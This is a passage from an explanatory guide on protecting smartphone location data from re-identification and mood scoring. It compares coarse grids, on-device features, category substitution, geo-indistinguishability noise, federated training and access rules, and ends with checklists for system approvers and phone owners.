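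Coarse locations do much less to prevent mood scoring. On a 2 km grid, Maya's gym, about 1.3 km from her home, could fall in the same square as her home, but her office and her sister's flat are too far away. If it did, her time at home would appear to rise from 65% to 92% instead of from 60% to 90%, which would barely change a depression model's output. Coarse locations better protect people who live, work and shop within a single square, such as students on a small campus.

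Recording less often has a similar effect. Phan and Le built their stress model on positions recorded every 20 minutes. At that rate, an app would miss some short stops but would still record an hour-long therapy appointment. An app would have to record far less often to make estimates of time at home unreliable, perhaps only when the user opens it. Long gaps don't make a trace anonymous either. The Japanese dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined used half-hour time steps, and two points were still enough to single out nearly everyone.

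### Calculating on the phone and deleting the coordinates

A phone can calculate mobility features itself, send only the results and delete the coordinates. *Optimizing Smartphone-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, a pilot trial of a treatment app, used a simple version of this approach. The phone assigned a random label, such as "ID78", to every place where a participant spent at least 30 minutes, and removed the raw locations before sending anything to the server. The researchers took the most common label between 3 and 6 a.m. as home and calculated the share of each week spent there.

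If coordinates are deleted and only summaries such as time at home are kept, a thief who copied the server's files would find no addresses or coordinates, but would still find the time at home and any mood score based on it. Deleting coordinates also prevents researchers from checking the summaries against a map, so if the software mistakes a night-shift nurse's hospital for her home, they can't correct the error.

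*The Association Between Home Stay and Symptom Severity in Major Depressive Disorder* shifted each participant's whole trace by a fixed random amount. Anyone who learns one true position, such as the participant's home address, can work out the shift and recover every other place. Replacing each place with a random label is safer, because learning which label stands for the home does not reveal where the other places are.

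To keep the mood score private as well, the phone would have to calculate it, show it only to its owner, and send out no features. An employer could still ask the owner to show them the screen.

### Replacing places with categories

Phan and Le's system replaces coordinates with hours spent in seven categories, such as home, school and recreation. To test whether this protects identity, they simulated an attacker who already knows who produced some of the daily records and tries to name the person behind each of the others. The weakest attacker knew 20% of the records and the strongest knew 80%. They ran the attack on the 48 students in StudentLife and on 83 people in Beijing from GeoLife, a dataset with much more frequent GPS readings. The table gives the share of records that the attacker matched to the right person on the first guess:

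| Data the attacker gets | Students, weakest to strongest attacker | Beijing, weakest to strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in seven categories | 15% to 25% | 36% to 47% |
| Detailed place types | Not tested | 96% to 99% |
| Five simple statistics of the day's coordinates | 57% to 73% | 51% to 63% |

The categories make students harder to identify, but they don't make the records anonymous. Random guessing would identify the right student about 2% of the time, so even the weakest attacker did seven times better than chance. With five guesses per record, that attacker found the right student 38% of the time using the categories, compared with 82% using the coordinate statistics. The attack treated each day separately, so someone with two weeks of one student's records would probably do better by combining the guesses.

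Removing coordinates from location data is not enough to prevent people from being identified. A list of the specific types of place someone visits, taken from the map database, identified people in Beijing almost perfectly. The list did better than the coordinate statistics because those reduce a whole day to a few averages and ranges. An attacker with the full coordinates could look up the place types and identify people just as well.

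The protection did not measurably reduce the stress model's accuracy on students who weren't in its training data. But the less private version in that comparison also used categories rather than raw coordinates, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by replacing a full trace with categories. Accuracy also varied so much between students that a small loss would have been hard to detect.

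Phan and Le wanted data that researchers could share and still use to recognize stress, so they kept the hours of work and recreation that their model needs. A university that received only these hours could still label a student as stressed, even though it couldn't look up where the student spent Friday night.

### Adding random noise

A phone can also report a position that is deliberately slightly wrong. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, defined how much protection this gives. Take any two true positions *x* and *x*′, a distance *d* apart, and any reported position *z*. A method satisfies geo-indistinguishability if

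*P*(reporting *z* from *x*) ≤ *e*^(*εd*) × *P*(reporting *z* from *x*′)

A smaller privacy parameter *ε* adds more noise and gives stronger protection. Suppose *ε* is 0.01 per meter. For two houses 10 meters apart, *e*^(*εd*) is about 1.1, so any reported position is at most 1.1 times as likely to come from one house as from the other, and an observer can hardly tell them apart. For two places a kilometer apart, the limit is about 22,000, which gives almost no protection. The method hides which building someone is in but reveals the part of town, which is enough to find a nearby restaurant.

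To achieve this, the phone moves each point in a random direction by a random distance *r*, with probability density *ε*²*re*^(−*εr*). *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati, 2015) gives the average distance as 2/*ε*, which is 200 meters when *ε* is 0.01 per meter. At that setting, about a quarter of points move less than 100 meters, and 4% move more than 500.

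The protection weakens when a phone reports the same place repeatedly, because the random errors largely cancel out when averaged. If Maya's phone reports a noisy position every five minutes during an eight-hour night, an observer gets 96 points whose average will typically be only about 22 meters from her true position. The formal guarantee also weakens. Andrés and colleagues show that *n* separately blurred points have a privacy parameter of *nε*, so after 96 points the limit for two houses 10 meters apart rises from 1.1 to about 15,000.

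In *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice*, Primault, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) tested this on real traces, including those of 61 GeoLife users with at least 30 days of data. They assumed a company knew each user's regular stops and tried to match them to anonymous traces with added noise. When the noise moved points by about 290 meters on average, the company could identify 90% of the users. At about 1.4 km, the strongest setting, it could still identify 63%. At that setting, 92% of the results of a search for nearby restaurants were useless, so the noise ruined the service without protecting most users. The attack worked on fewer than 10% of San Francisco taxi drivers, who share many of the same stops.

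Chatzikokolakis and colleagues propose drawing a "fence" around places such as home and work. Every position inside the fence produces the same distribution of reported locations, so an observer can eventually identify the fenced area but not the building within it. This prevents an observer from finding Maya's address by averaging many reports, but the observer can still infer her mood score from how long she stays inside the fence.

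Adding noise to locations can disrupt a mood model that isn't designed for it. If the noise changes every five minutes, a phone on a bedside table appears to jump a few hundred meters at a time, and it would often count as moving under the speed rule that Saeb and colleagues used. But an analyst who knows about the noise can average neighboring points to reduce it. Maya's office is almost 4 km from her home, so an analyst would rarely mistake one for the other because of 200-meter errors.

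Much more destructive methods can still leave some mood features intact. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the squares of the map separately for each person, so that neighboring squares no longer lay next to each other. This made homes and workplaces much harder to find, but it also made the data nearly useless for most studies of how a population moves. Shuffling doesn't change when each person is in each square or for how long, so Maya's time at home and her entropy would stay the same, although her total distance and location variance would be meaningless.

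### Federated training

In federated training, several sites build a model together without pooling their data. Each site trains a copy on its own records and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back for another round.

Kalpande and colleagues used this method for their mood model, treating each of six countries as one site. All six shared one part of the model, which used the phone features available in every country. Each country also had its own part, which used the other features recorded there. Only the weights of the shared part left each country. The best version went through 50 rounds of exchange.

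Federated training may reduce accuracy, but it is hard to tell by how much. In India, Mexico, Paraguay and the United Kingdom, the federated model beat models trained on pooled data by a wide margin, while in China the best pooled models did better (about 0.61 against 0.52). But the pooled models could use only the features shared by all six countries, so the comparison partly measures the value of the extra features. A fair test would train the same two-part model on pooled data. Kalpande and colleagues also cite an earlier study of mood and depression in which federated training performed about 10% to 15% worse than central training.

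The privacy gain is smaller than the phrase "the data never leave" suggests. Each site is a country, so a student in Denmark still has to hand over a location record to whoever runs the Danish server. Training on each phone separately would avoid that, but the study didn't test it. Attackers have also in some cases used model updates to infer sensitive facts or reconstruct parts of the original data, and Kalpande and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no formal guarantee against this. They suggest adding noise to the updates and using secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined update from all sites. Phan and Le mention another attack, in which a participant sends false updates to corrupt the model.

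Federated training does nothing to prevent a conclusion about mood, because its purpose is to build a model that draws one.

### Limiting who may see and use the score

Most technical measures, other than collecting no data, still leave a usable mood score, so the effect on the person depends on who receives it. Phan and Le give the example of a university that flags students as "at-risk" and makes them attend unwelcome meetings, which could increase their stress. If only the student saw the score, they might decide to take a weekend off.

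A useful rule specifies who may see the score and what they may do with it. A clinic could let a patient's psychiatrist see the score and phone the patient, but bar billing staff from opening it and everyone from passing it to an insurer. The software can enforce part of this by restricting access and recording who has opened each file. The clinic can also set a date for deleting the scores, because a hacker who steals them would ignore the rule and a new owner could change it.

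Such rules do more to prevent harm from a mood score than adding noise or using federated training. They are also easier to break, since they rely on the honesty of an organization that may profit from breaking them. The safest design combines the rules with deleting data, so the organization has as little as possible to misuse.

### For someone approving a system

An ethics committee or a clinic manager can't rely on an app store's privacy label. The two apps that EFF found sending precise coordinates to BidMachine did so without first showing a notice, and neither listed location among the data it might share with other companies. A technical reviewer can check what an app sends as EFF did, by inspecting its network traffic on a test phone.

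| Before approving, check that | This doesn't protect against |
|---|---|
| A questionnaire or interview couldn't do the job without location | Misuse of the answers |
| The app records the coarsest and rarest positions that still work | A score based on time at home |
| The phone calculates the features and deletes the coordinates | A score based on the features, or someone recognizing a person from them |
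| Someone has tried to re-identify people in the data that leave the phone, assuming a well-informed attacker | Attacks that the tester didn't think of |
| Any added noise still protects a home after weeks of repeated visits | A score based on the pattern of movement |
| A test of the network traffic finds no location going to advertisers | Other apps on the same phone, or a later update |
| Written rules name who may see the score, what they may do with it and when they must delete it | Theft, or people who ignore the rules |

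### For a phone owner

iPhone owners can see which apps have location access, and turn off Precise Location for each one, under Settings > Privacy & Security > Location Services. Android 17 makes the choice between precise and approximate location clearer in the permission prompt. It also shows an indicator when an app uses location, and tapping it lists the apps that have used location recently.

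Android 17 has a location button that gives an app access to the user's precise position for a single session. Google requires apps built for Android 17 to use the button, at a minimum, for tasks that need a precise position only once, such as finding a nearby shop.

Two other iPhone settings have similar names but different functions. Apple's *Limit precise location from mobile networks* describes a setting that limits the location data available to the carrier and has no effect on apps. It works only on certain models, including the iPhone Air, 16e and 17e, and with certain carriers. Boost Mobile is the only US carrier Apple lists. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Adds These New Features to Find My, Including 'Hide Location'* (2026) covers Hide Location, which pauses sharing with chosen people until the end of the day.

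| Setting | This doesn't protect against |
|---|---|
| Set location access to Never for apps that don't need it | A rough position from the internet address, the carrier's records, or copies already sold |
| Choose Ask Next Time on an iPhone, or use Android 17's location button, for occasional needs | What the app does with the position it gets |
| Turn off Precise Location on an iPhone, or choose Approximate on Android | A record of when you are at home and when you are across town |
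| Delete the advertising ID on Android, or turn off Allow Apps to Request to Track on an iPhone | Someone recognizing you from your home and workplace |
| Turn on Limit Precise Location if your iPhone and carrier support it | Any app that has location permission |
| Use Hide Location in Find My on iOS 27 | Apps, advertisers and data brokers |
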